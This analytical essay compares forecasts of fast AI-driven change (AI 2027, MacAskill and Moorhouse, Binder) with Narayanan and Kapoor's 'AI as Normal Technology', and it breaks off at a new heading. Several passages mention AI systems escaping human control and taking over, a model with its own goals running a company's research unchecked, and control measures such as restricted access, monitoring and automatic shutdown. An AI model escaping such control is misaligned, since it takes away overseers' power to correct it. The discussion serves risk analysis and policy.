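Physical inputs need not stay fixed if machines can build laboratories, chip plants and power stations by themselves. In the past, people had to operate the machines, so a country that kept adding machines eventually ran out of workers. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that robots could remove this limit, allowing factories to build more factories through many doublings.

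Robots were not ready for this in 2025. The authors compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person. They expected AI research to improve robot control and mass production to make robots cheaper, as it did with solar panels, whose price per watt has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976.

They base their estimate of the speed on how long construction takes today. A high-tech factory or power plant takes one to three years to build, not counting permits, and Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in ten months. If automated factories can copy themselves in two years and three quarters of them are busy doing so, the stock grows 1.75-fold every two years and doubles about every two and a half. They think growth could eventually be much faster, because fruit flies can double their biomass in under a week. That shows physics allows complicated things to copy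 themselves quickly, but it is weak evidence about factories, which also need land, suppliers and planning permission.

In this view, the limits set by energy and materials are distant. Solar panels over less than 2 per cent of the oceans or deserts could supply a hundred times today's energy. The paper calculates that these panels would need 20 billion tons of copper, about three times all known and estimated resources. It replies that the earth's crust contains vastly more copper in poorer rock, and that better panels might need less of it. This is a good answer to the worry that the world will run out of copper, but it leaves open how quickly anyone could open the mines.

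Forethought's researchers have since treated the subject separately. *The industrial explosion* sets out three stages:

- AI directs human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years.
- Robot factories run without people and copy themselves about once a year.
- Very small machines assemble structures to order, within the limits of physics.

In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for an economy that doubles every week.

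The diffusion objection applies most strongly to the stage in which AI directs human workers, even though that stage needs the fewest new machines. Companies would have to let AI systems reorganise the work of millions of employees almost at once. The factory owners in David's history took decades to rearrange their buildings around the electric motor, despite the large benefits.

Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works for the funder Coefficient Giving, used input-output tables to make a more detailed estimate of how fast an automated economy could grow. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026) starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. He assumes no further inventions and no recursive self-improvement.

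Binder uses the US government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. An aluminium smelter, for example, buys electricity, ore and machinery. He replaces human workers with robots and chips, which the economy can manufacture like anything else. He then applies a method developed by the mathematician John von Neumann to find the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together.

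Physical output could double about once a year. Even with construction delays, it would double in well under two years. Doubling would take 20 months if people consumed half the output instead of reinvesting it, and closer to two years if the economy burned no fossil fuels. Today's economy grows much more slowly because extra factories would have no one to staff them, so people consume about four fifths of what they produce and spend most of the rest on replacing worn-out equipment.

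These rates apply to an economy that is already automated. Starting from today's economy, Binder expects total output to take several years to double. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and two more to double again, because power stations need so much capital. Machine tools would also be scarce at first. So even on his account, physical constraints would slow growth in the first years of an industrial explosion, which matter most to anyone deciding what to prepare for now.

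Binder's estimate counts against the claim that factories cannot multiply this fast. But it is a maximum for an economy where robots can do every job and owners want growth above almost everything else. He admits that present AI systems are not close to AGI and that he has failed to automate his own job. He also expects regulation to slow the build-out, although in Forethought's interview *How fast is post AGI growth* he defends roughly annual doubling even under heavy regulation. He thinks no ban would last, because if one country forbade the robots, another would allow them and soon have a much larger industrial base.

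He answers the diffusion objection by arguing that a few more years of diffusion hardly matter when nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. He expects AI workers to enter the economy much as skilled employees do, without the long rebuilding that cars and railways required. A few years would make little difference, but the critics think diffusion may take decades, and a forty-year delay would matter a great deal to someone choosing a research topic today. The comparison with skilled employees is also more convincing for software work than for factory work, which requires someone to build and install robots first.

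### The challenges, and why some cannot wait

MacAskill and Moorhouse use the term "grand challenges" for developments whose handling could shape the long-term future. Their list is long:

- AI systems that escape human control and take over.
- New weapons, such as engineered diseases, swarms of tiny drones and much larger nuclear arsenals.
- A small group using AI to seize power, perhaps through an army that obeys it without question.
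- Technologies that let a government make its values permanent.
- The rights and welfare of AI systems, if any of them can suffer.
- Claims to resources in space.
- Competition that rewards whoever takes the least care over safety.
- AI that improves public reasoning or damages it.

They add the chance of great wealth, which people could share widely or fail to share, and discoveries that nobody can foresee.

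MacAskill and Moorhouse think superintelligence could handle some of these problems when it arrives. They see limited value in preparing for advanced nanotechnology now, because it would probably come late. But other problems could come before any AI able to solve them. For example, someone inside a government or an AI company might use a moderately capable system to seize power, and that person would then control the better systems that came later.

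Some opportunities also disappear. Treaties take years to negotiate. Politicians serve fixed terms, so whoever is in office when the explosion begins may stay there through most of it. Two rival countries might agree today to share the benefits of superintelligence, whichever builds it first, since a guaranteed fifth of the gains is better than a one-in-five chance of all of them. After one country has built it, that country has no reason to sign such an agreement.

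The agenda also raises the concern that the people who most need good advice will be slow to use AI. At the time, American and British civil servants in sensitive areas could not easily use the best public models. The agenda calls for governments to change their purchasing and privacy rules early and to start training staff. These steps are meant to speed up the diffusion of AI where it would help most but is expected to be slow.

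### Asymmetric acceleration

Technology would speed up, but people, institutions and slow experiments would not. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this "asymmetric acceleration" and compare it to living through the last century's inventions while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. The asymmetry matters because history would have turned out the same if everything, including people, had sped up tenfold. In their example, events speed up tenfold but people do not, so the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

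MacAskill and Moorhouse thus accept much of step 2 of the diffusion objection. But they expect technology to outpace slow institutions, whereas the critics expect slow institutions to hold technology back. Either could happen, depending on the technology. A hospital that is slow to approve a diagnostic tool also delays any harm the tool might do, but a slow parliament doesn't delay a weapon that a small group can build without its permission.

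The concession weakens the century-in-a-decade calculation, though. The calculation uses an equation fitted to total factor productivity, which a new invention raises only after firms start using it. For productivity to rise 50-fold in ten years, the world would have to both discover and adopt three centuries' worth of inventions in that time, and slow institutions make this hard to believe.

The calculation is easier to defend if it is read as a forecast of knowledge alone, but it then covers much less of what made the last century so disruptive. According to a footnote, a fixed lag of a few years between research and its effects would only postpone the century of progress. That holds if every invention waits equally long. If inventions compete for the same engineers, managers and regulators, the lag grows as more inventions arrive.

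So the paper makes a much stronger case for fast discovery than for fast change throughout the economy. Its agenda can still be worthwhile if adoption is slow, to the extent that the grand challenges come from inventions a few actors could use. Slow adoption does more to weaken forecasts of shared abundance and a transformed economy, because these depend on wide adoption.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind it. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that can help with AI research. By early 2026, its internal model, Agent-1, has made the company's algorithmic progress 50 per cent faster.

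Change outside the laboratory is much less dramatic over the same period. AI assistants that can order food or add up a spreadsheet appear in mid-2025, but they are not widely used because they are unreliable and the best ones cost hundreds of dollars a month. By early 2026, some people are automating routine parts of their jobs. The economic effects are largest in the AI industry, where company revenues triple over 2025 and annual spending on data centres doubles to $400 billion.

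The scenario thus combines slow diffusion with fast internal progress. OpenBrain cites the danger of its research models as a reason to tell the public less about them, and outsiders learn of each advance later and later. The early risks don't depend on wide adoption either. Agent-1 is good at hacking and could help terrorists design a biological weapon if its training to refuse failed. If Chinese spies stole the model, China could speed up its own research by nearly half.

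Physical constraints also matter in the story. Export controls leave China with about 12 per cent of the world's computing power for AI, much of it from older or smuggled chips, and its leading company stays about six months behind. Its talented researchers cannot make up for the missing hardware, so the government pools the companies' chips and builds a huge data centre at a nuclear power station.

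In a footnote, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors describe the scenario's timeline as something like their mode, the single most likely course of events. Their median date for AGI was somewhat later. In an interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing, and that they wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. A detailed story is almost certain to be wrong somewhere, so one missed date is little evidence against the general forecast. For the same reason, getting a few details right is not strong evidence for the rest.

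Kokotajlo and colleagues predict that superhuman AI will have a larger impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution had. The diffusion objection applies much more strongly to this prediction than to the speed-up inside OpenBrain. A company can use Agent-1 in its own research as soon as the model is ready, but an impact larger than the Industrial Revolution's within ten years would also require farms, factories and governments around the world to change.

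## April to September 2025: AI as Normal Technology

Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute twelve days after the *AI 2027* scenario appeared. The timing was a coincidence, but many readers treated the essay as the main alternative to the scenario. The essay remains the fullest statement of the diffusion objection.

"AI as Normal Technology" counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. The paper rejects the view of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent. It predicts that people will stay in control of AI without drastic policies or scientific breakthroughs, and that AI's large economic effects will take decades. It calls this the median outcome and gives no probabilities.

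### Four stages, each with a speed limit

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a new AI method to its effects on society into four stages, and call whatever holds a stage back a "speed limit". The table follows Narayanan's World Bank conference slides on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay.

| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
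| Innovation | An AI code editor | Studies of whether a product helps professionals | A capable system may still be unreliable |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | People have to learn to use it, and to use it safely |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

The number of AI papers doubles in less than two years, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the field's central ideas change as quickly. They point out that researchers neglected neural networks for decades, and that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, has dominated for most of a decade. They also cite a study of more than a billion citations, which found that new ideas struggle more to break through in fields that publish more papers. The limit on invention is the weakest of their speed limits, since researchers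 may also stick with an idea because it keeps working.

**Innovation.** Newer methods usually reduce the work of building an application. A language model makes it almost trivial to build a translation app, for example. But the systems that choose what people see on social media still need roughly a million lines of ordinary code around the learning model. Reliability is also a problem, because few customers would accept an agent that books the wrong flight one time in ten, even though it clearly has the capability to book the right one. Much of what an organisation knows is also unwritten, so developers may have to learn it separately in each industry, or even in each firm.

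Benchmarks leave out much of this work. A model that sorts legal requests by area of law is easy to grade because there are correct answers. Drafting a filing is much harder to grade, since two good lawyers can disagree about how to do it, but automating it would change the profession far more.

**Early adoption and adaptation.** People change their habits slowly but fairly predictably. Institutions are less predictable, and *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* gives the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the harm from the delay is obvious. Laws can speed up this stage. In 2000, for example, the United States made electronic signatures legally valid, which helped people trust online business.

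Narayanan also discusses radiology in his slides. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years. Forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades. Narayanan says this does not seem to be because of any known skill at which radiologists beat AI, and suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks.

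The stages also depend on each other. A company often learns what its product lacks only after people have used it, so each improvement has to wait for some adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this loop between innovation and diffusion to take decades, as it did with electricity and computers.

### Evidence from older kinds of AI

Much of the evidence for these speed limits comes from systems that are quite unlike a chatbot.

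Narayanan, Kapoor and two colleagues had earlier listed about 50 applications that predict a person's behaviour or prospects, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, so that an institution can decide how to treat that person. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. Narayanan and Kapoor attributed this largely to safety, since it is harder to foresee how a complicated model will fail.

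The list shows that institutions making decisions with serious consequences can ignore newer methods for a very long time, but caution may not be the reason. Narayanan and Kapoor also believe that chance plays such a large part in many social outcomes that no method can predict them much better than people already do. If so, a court that keeps its old formula loses very little, and its delay is weak evidence about how it would treat a far better tool. Language models can also be used without an institution's approval, since a caseworker can paste a file into a chatbot whatever software the agency has bought.

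Epic's sepsis tool, which missed two thirds of sepsis cases in hospitals, had looked accurate in testing partly because it used data on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis. In effect, the tool was getting part of the answer from the doctors it was supposed to warn. Similarly, a language model's training data can contain the questions that researchers later use to test it, so the warning about test results applies to language models too.

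But the case is poor evidence that hospitals adopt AI slowly. The title of the paper that exposed the failure describes the tool as "widely implemented". Hospitals had adopted it before anyone outside the company had shown that it worked. A safety-critical field can evidently adopt a bad tool quickly, which is a reason to regulate such tools and not to count on caution to slow their adoption.

Better software let self-driving cars drive in more realistic conditions, which gave developers better data for improving the software. Unlike AlphaZero's self-play, this loop took more than two decades, because safety limited how far developers could expand their tests in each round.

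Whether language models face the same delay depends on where they can practise. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra, who studies how soon powerful AI might arrive, and Narayanan discuss agents that book travel. Cotra describes two sources of delay in Narayanan's argument: developers have to wait for the agent to fail in real use, and customers may not want to use an agent that could fail them. She asks whether an agent could learn most of what it needs from games, code and simulations instead. Narayanan answers that if such training carried over well to open-ended tasks, it would be strong evidence against his speed limit.

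A wrong booking is also much less serious than a crash, so developers can tolerate more failures while the agent learns. AI research is even less like driving, because a failed experiment usually wastes computing time and injures nobody. The history of self-driving cars is therefore much stronger evidence for slow progress with surgical robots than for slow progress inside an AI laboratory.

### If AI methods improved arbitrarily fast

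Narayanan and Kapoor claim that their argument applies "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up". Suppose that researchers need three years to invent a method, companies need another four to build a reliable medical product with it, and hospitals need another fifteen to reorganise around the product. If AI could invent the method overnight, patients would wait nineteen years instead of twenty-two.

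"AI as Normal Technology" gives another reason to expect gradual change. When machines take over a task, it becomes cheap, and people turn to work that machines can't yet do, including work that doesn't exist today. If AGI means a system that can perform every economically valuable task, then automation keeps changing what such a system must be able to do, because it changes which tasks are valuable. The bottleneck model of Aghion and colleagues is similar.

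The hospital example assumes that faster invention leaves the other nineteen years unchanged. But unwritten knowledge is an obstacle only while AI is bad at learning on the job. An AI that learned a hospital's unwritten routines as quickly as a new doctor does would shorten the four years of product development, and it might also help managers with the reorganisation. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that licensing laws would remain.

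Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that anyone could build such a quick learner in a laboratory. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), a joint article with members of the AI 2027 team, explains that the two think "strong AGI" would require a feedback loop with the real world, which would limit the pace. So the claim about arbitrarily fast methods allows for any amount of progress in the laboratory, but it assumes that this progress alone won't produce a system that can learn any job. Someone who thinks it could will not find the claim reassuring.

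### Power instead of intelligence

Writers who worry about superintelligence often put animals, people and future machines on a single scale of intelligence, with the machines far above everyone else. Narayanan and Kapoor think that nobody can measure intelligence on such a scale and that it is the wrong thing to measure. They care about power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment.

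People today are biologically much like their distant ancestors, but knowledge and tools have given them the power to alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as another tool, and they see no useful sense in which it is more intelligent than people who use it. There are exceptions such as chess, where machines are so much faster that a human partner can hardly do better than accept the machine's move, but they think few important tasks are like chess. When a task needs superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part and leave people in charge of the rest.

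This changes where they look for safety. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely. The danger arises if growing capability gives AI systems more power, and that power leads to a loss of human control. On their account, people who fear superintelligence despair of keeping very capable systems from gaining power, so they concentrate on alignment, which means making systems act as people intend. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep the systems from gaining the power. They suggest familiar engineering methods:

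- Give a system access only to what its task requires.
- Monitor it and audit its work.
- Make its actions reversible where possible.
- Stop it automatically when it crosses a set limit.

They expect a growing share of human work to consist of this kind of control.

The argument is a useful correction to the assumption that an AI system that outperforms people in tests will gain power over them. A brilliant system with no access to money, machinery or other computers can do much less than a mediocre one that runs a power grid. But someone has to decide to withhold that access, and a company in a race has reasons to grant it. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that companies will always be tempted to let AI do whole jobs without human checks. They think poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be profitable, and they want regulation for cases where the risk of losses is not enough to deter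 companies. They point to self-driving cars, where Waymo has the best safety record of the companies they compare and is also ahead commercially, while Cruise was due to close and Uber sold its self-driving unit. They acknowledge that safety was not rewarded in the same way in social media, because the harm was hard to trace to a product and regulators were slow.

Comparing AI with people who use AI is reassuring only if the people contribute something. If research or hacking turns out like chess, the human partner will mostly approve what the machine proposes. The comparison also leaves out differences between groups of people, and those with the best AI may gain a great deal of power over those without it.

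Finally, Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and would need a study of its own. That is a sensible limit for one essay, but several of the dangers on MacAskill and Moorhouse's list involve weapons or obedient armies, so the essay cannot show that research on those dangers is misdirected.

### Why they stop at Part II

Part II of the essay describes a world with much more advanced AI than today's, in which people still hold power and spend much of their working time controlling AI. Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim that progress ends there, but they decline to predict what comes next. They write that at the start of the Industrial Revolution, it would have been useful to think about how to prepare for an industrial world but futile to try to predict electricity or computers. They expect that people will be better able to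 see what follows once the world of Part II arrives.

Members of the AI 2027 team have pressed Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor to say what they expect 2035 or 2045 to look like. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they answer that 2027 will look much like 2025, and that detailed scenarios of later decades make sense only within the AI 2027 team's worldview. They add that people's choices could still produce very different futures, even one like *AI 2027*.

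Waiting is reasonable if the next stage approaches slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor say they see no need to look further ahead because they reject a fast takeoff, but their opponents dispute that the approach will be slow. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that a loop of self-improvement will begin within two to ten years and remove most of the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Someone who thinks this has even a modest chance of happening can agree that the details are unpredictable and still want some preparation to begin early. A country in 1780 that expected an electricity grid within five years would have had good reason to start training engineers, even though nobody could yet have designed the grid.

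### The September restatement

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor restated their view in "A Guide to Understanding AI as Normal Technology." They argue that a long causal chain connects increases in AI capability to effects on society, and that people can intervene at every link. They conclude that there is less need to worry about how fast capability grows, and that efforts to gain AI's benefits and address its risks should focus mainly on deployment.

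This fits a diagnostic tool for hospitals well. A regulator can refuse to approve it, a hospital can decline to buy it, a doctor can overrule it, and a court can award damages when it harms a patient. Far fewer of these checks apply when an AI company uses an unreleased model for its own research. The company has no customers to persuade, so it has most of the control over how the model is used. If such a model can do serious harm, people outside the company need some influence before it is released. One aim of the research that the critics call misdirected is to work out what form that influence should take.

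The guide also cites the behaviour of AI companies as evidence of slow adoption. OpenAI now sends engineers to help customers such as the farm machinery maker John Deere, where they work on pesticide recommendations. This suggests that OpenAI does not expect better models alone to remove every barrier to adoption, or at least not soon. But OpenAI's behaviour is weak evidence against an intelligence explosion, because a company can earn money from such customers while it automates its own research.

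**Separate arguments about the economy and safety.** Narayanan and Kapoor say that their economic and safety conclusions rest largely on different arguments. The two share a few premises, notably that superintelligence is incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. The economic argument is that greater capability won't overcome the barriers to diffusion. The safety argument is that people can control AI without first solving alignment, and that controlling it doesn't look particularly hard. A reader can accept one argument and reject the other without contradiction. They report that the economic argument has been especially popular, including with people responsible for AI strategy in various industries.

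By Narayanan and Kapoor's own account, someone convinced that AI will take thirty years to transform medicine has not yet learned much about whether an AI company can control the systems it runs this year. Most of the governance research in question is about safety and the misuse of power, so slow economic change is not enough to show that it is misdirected. The critic also needs to argue that control is fairly easy, and that argument would have to hold even if AI spread slowly.

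### Can anything refute the thesis?

Some readers complain that "normal technology" covers almost any future. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites an interview in which Narayanan seems to describe chief executives leaving most of their big decisions to AI systems. The writer doubts that such systems could be anything less than AGI or something very close to it.

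Narayanan and Kapoor partly invite this complaint. In their guide to understanding AI as normal technology, they write that many readers will find their thesis "almost tautological", and they call it "a very weak claim". Its core is an account of how technology affects society, which they do not tie to any particular effect of AI. They say anyone who shares this account already accepts the thesis.

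But if the thesis is only that AI affects the world through products, users and institutions, *AI 2027* doesn't contradict it. OpenBrain's Agent-1 also affects the world by being useful to OpenBrain's own researchers. A claim this weak can't show that anybody is studying the wrong problem. The diffusion objection needs the stronger forecast that large effects will take decades, and evidence can count against that forecast.

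Narayanan and Kapoor offer some tests of their view in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They add that an experiment in which people give a small bonus to charity would not settle the question of persuasion, because people often donate willingly.

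The prediction about forecasting is harder to test. "AI as Normal Technology" predicts that teams of trained people with simple automated tools will come close to the best possible accuracy. The guide adds that this limit can shift as data improves, and that advances in AI will often improve people's performance too. Both sides of the comparison may therefore improve together, so a clear test would have to fix in advance which tools the people may use. Even a clear result would be better evidence about the limits of AI capability than about how long hospitals take to adopt AI.

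The joint article contains a more direct test. Kapoor and colleagues write that if strong AGI is developed and deployed within the next decade, the normal technology view has failed or is no longer useful. But anyone who waited for this sign before preparing would start too late, and the sign might be hard to interpret if a company built strong AGI and used it only internally.

An earlier signal could come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, Narayanan and Kapoor's project for testing AI agents. They plan to turn it into a warning system that reports when agents become capable enough to transform a particular field. They expect such capability to be necessary for a large impact but not always sufficient, and according to the subtitle of another essay on their list, no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. Crossing a threshold would therefore not refute their forecast, but it would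 allow a fair test of it. If agents could do most of a law firm's work and firms barely changed for ten years, that would support the claim that speed limits exist. If firms changed within a year or two, that would be strong evidence against the forecast of decades. Narayanan and Kapoor don't specify in the guide how many years would lead them to give up the forecast.

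## 2025: the reply that capability matters before it spreads

In the summer of 2025, the *AI 2027* team replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The team thinks law firms and similar organisations are not the adopters that matter. If that is right, watching law firms for ten years is not a good test. Much of the reply concerns who adopts AI first and what they can do with it before anyone else catches up.

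### Bold adopters and cautious ones

Two days before the AI Futures Project's researchers started writing, the social network X released an untested update of its chatbot, Grok, to the public. Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and produced violent abuse for hours. The company briefly took it offline, and after it returned, millions of people kept asking it factual questions. The researchers thought this was inconsistent with the idea that fear of small errors will delay AI for decades. They think Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious institutions, but that the most aggressive adopters determine how fast AI spreads.

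A hospital that wants a sepsis prediction tool has to hold meetings, pay the supplier, connect the tool to its records and train its doctors, and even the boldest hospitals do this carefully. A doctor can use a general chatbot without any of these steps. One of the researchers, a doctor in the San Francisco Bay Area, says he and his colleagues type in a treatment plan and ask the model whether it sees any red flags. Lawyers use chatbots too, which becomes public when one of them cites a case that doesn't exist. The researchers quote surveys in which most doctors and lawyers report such use. Nobody would have broken company policy to use a formula for predicting reoffending, but the researchers think language models spread so easily because people can consult them much as they would consult a paralegal.

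This is a good answer to anyone who thinks institutions decide when their staff start using AI, but it is less clear how much that use changes. A doctor who asks an AI for red flags still sees the same patients, in the same building, under the same liability rules. The factory owners David describes also bought electric motors long before they rebuilt their factories, and the early motors did little for output.

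Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that people used generative AI for only a small part of their working hours. The AI Futures Project replies that time is a poor measure of importance, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon. Its researchers also mention a suspicion that US officials took a set of tariff rates from a chatbot in the spring of 2025, which would have required only a single session. The US government denied this and nobody has shown that it happened, so the example illustrates the argument but is not evidence for it.

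*Lab vs. Life* suggests that bold adopters could pressure others to adopt AI. Start-ups, countries with few rules, or companies that ignore the rules, as Uber ignored taxi laws, might use AI to outcompete more careful rivals. This pressure is strongest where customers can switch freely. Passengers could try Uber as soon as it reached their city, but a patient who needs surgery can't easily choose an unlicensed hospital. The Grok episode may not generalize either, because a company that will risk embarrassment with a chatbot might be much more careful with a power station.

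### Laboratories, governments and armies

The reply depends less on doctors and lawyers than these examples suggest. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the adopters that matter most are the AI companies themselves, the government (especially politicians and their staff) and the military. If these three adopted AI quickly, much of the scenario could unfold while most of the economy carried on as before.

The reply is strongest when applied to the AI companies. They face little regulation, their employees are unusually good at using AI, and few obstacles keep them from using a new model as soon as it works. The AI Futures Project notes that they already do this, and quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the most significant thing about advanced AI may be that it can speed up AI research.

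The evidence on governments and armies is weaker. The researchers cite a survey in which about half of government employees reported using AI at least several times a week, and $800 million in contracts between the US Defense Department and four AI companies, which came more than a year earlier than in their scenario. But the contracts show only that the department plans to use AI for something, and officials can draft letters with a chatbot without changing how the state makes decisions.

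Narayanan and Kapoor left military AI out of their essay. The researchers appreciate the pair's openness about this, but argue that nobody can dismiss an arms race without considering the military. They add that American forces depend on models from civilian companies, so a government worried about military strength may hesitate to restrict those companies even when it should.

They concede that industry faces more barriers, especially where adoption requires building robots and refitting factories. They expect very capable AI to help there too, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. That is a large assumption, and a reader who doubts that any laboratory will build superintelligence has no reason to accept it.

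### Why teenagers learn to drive faster than computers

Self-driving cars were among Narayanan and Kapoor's main examples of a speed limit. The AI Futures Project answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, and that some drive passably after ten or twenty hours. If the world limited how fast anyone could learn to drive, teenagers would face the same limit. Its researchers suggest that self-driving cars took two decades because the software has poor data efficiency, which means it needs far more examples than a person to learn the same thing. They expect data efficiency to improve along with other AI skills and see no reason why it should stop at the human level.

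They say the same about knowledge of society, which Narayanan and Kapoor think AI can extend only through slow experiments on people and organisations. Some people become excellent social scientists largely by reading history and talking to others. ChatGPT holds a few hundred million conversations a day, and an efficient enough learner might learn a lot from them.

One reader of the reply, who has taught adults to ride motorcycles, doubts that data efficiency alone explains how quickly the teenager learns. Cornering on a motorcycle requires moving the handlebars counterintuitively, yet students do it correctly once the teacher tells them to look where they want to go. The reader suspects that students reuse abilities that evolved for other purposes, such as balance. If so, an AI system might need a lot of general training before it could learn a new job quickly. But developers would need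 to do that training only once, because they can copy the result.

The answer also works better for learning a task than for proving that a system does it safely. Regulators license a teenager after a short test because they know a lot about how people drive. They know much less about a new machine, and fatal crashes are so rare per mile that a company has to drive its cars a very long way to show that they are safer than people. Better data efficiency doesn't reduce that distance. An AI company doesn't need such proof to try a new model on its own research.

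In a conversation with Narayanan about speed limits, Cotra imagined how a company might get round the shortage of real-world examples. Ten million practice runs on video games could teach a system to learn so well that it would need only 10,000 examples of a lawyer's longer tasks, instead of another ten million. She thinks present systems may lack just one or two abilities, such as noticing their own mistakes and learning from little data, and that reliability could follow quickly once they have them. Narayanan expects reliability to take much longer, though he granted that this isn't logically required.

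They agreed that nobody measures this kind of learning well, because testers rarely know whether a model has already seen the material. Narayanan would be most convinced by a system that had learned mostly in a laboratory to do a real-world task, such as planning a wedding or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client.

### The decoupling argument

The point about AI companies supports a more general argument, the decoupling argument:

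1. AI capability grows through research, which takes computing power, data, money and skilled work.
2. Through internal deployment, a company can use its newest system for some of that work before selling the system to anyone.
3. Capability can therefore rise quickly while the rest of the economy barely changes.
4. So slow diffusion is no evidence that capability is growing slowly.

Suppose a country has 160 million workers, of whom 10,000 do research for AI companies. If all 10,000 handed their research over to AI, only about 0.006 per cent of workers would have changed how they work. A national survey of AI use would miss this, and productivity statistics would show little until the resulting systems reached customers.

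Much of this research improves software, which a company can do without new factories or customers. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes better software as already driving fast progress in AI.

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, defines the "diffusion gap" in his Astral Codex Ten post *My AI Opinions* as the time between the arrival of AI that could do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs and the point when AI does even half of them. The gap might be two years or thirty, and either length is compatible with the AI arriving suddenly or gradually.

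Step 4 is slightly too strong. An observation counts against a hypothesis if it is less likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false, and slow diffusion is probably a little less likely when capability is growing fast. Customers pay for some of the computing power, so a company whose products nobody adopts may struggle to afford its next training run unless its investors are willing to wait for returns. Use also produces data about where a system fails. Slow diffusion is therefore weak evidence of slow capability growth, and it is weaker still if capability growth depends little on revenue and usage data.

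The argument also shows only that capability can get far ahead of AI's use in the economy. The size of the gap depends on how much AI helps with AI research, and a company could use its best model every day without saving much time.

This argument is strongest against people who cite flat productivity figures as proof that AI has stalled. It has less force against Narayanan and Kapoor, who already expect AI to do better on tests than at work. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, their joint article with the *AI 2027* team in Asterisk, both camps expect AI systems to match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

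They attribute this to the tests. A system might fix the bugs in SWE-Bench, a collection of real software problems, better than any person and still be unable to replace a software engineer. The *AI 2027* team agrees that test scores overstate usefulness, but thinks the gap is smaller, and it treats some tests, such as RE-Bench, as important evidence of how close AI research is to being automated. The two groups disagree about whether a laboratory can produce abilities that work outside it.

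Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the scenario's writers, published a forecast called *What 2026 Looks Like* in 2021. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor call his predictions about the technology eerily accurate, but say that those about its social effects mostly missed, as he has admitted. They take this to show that society is harder to predict than technology. His record is also a reason to give his forecasts of capability some weight, although one forecaster is a small sample.

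### Governing systems that nobody outside has seen

If an AI system can matter before it spreads, rules that begin at public release come too late. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, made this point early in the year in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025). Car makers run crash tests and toy makers check for choking hazards before selling their products because the main risk is to the customer. According to METR, many AI companies' safety policies also centre on testing before release, as did earlier work by outside testers, including METR itself. But a car still in the factory can't hurt many people, while an unreleased model could if someone stole it or an employee misused it.

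Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for signs of deception, followed in April 2025 with *AI Behind Closed Doors*. Its researchers wrote that governance of internal deployment "appears absent" and made five recommendations. In *Our current governance efforts*, Apollo calls the subject neglected and says it wants to turn such research into policies that industry and governments can use.

They worry most about two scenarios. In one, a company uses a system with its own goals for AI research, and people lose control of it. In the other, a company or small group accumulates power through its internal systems without outsiders noticing.

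OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. This shows how far behind the public can be, though it isn't evidence that internal deployment is dangerous, since no disaster followed. A delay matters more when progress is faster. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's aggressive scenario, where AI research effort grows 25-fold in a year, it would grow fivefold in six months.

The critics share part of this concern. In the joint Asterisk article, Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the *AI 2027* team that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic, and that governments should watch for one. They want information about new capabilities, safety incidents and methods of control to flow quickly from the companies to the public. They expect real-world bottlenecks to prevent an explosion, but they support openness because it is useful either way. Their call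 for governments to watch for an explosion makes it hard to dismiss research on internal deployment as misdirected, because that research studies the same risk.

### How much adoption each danger needs

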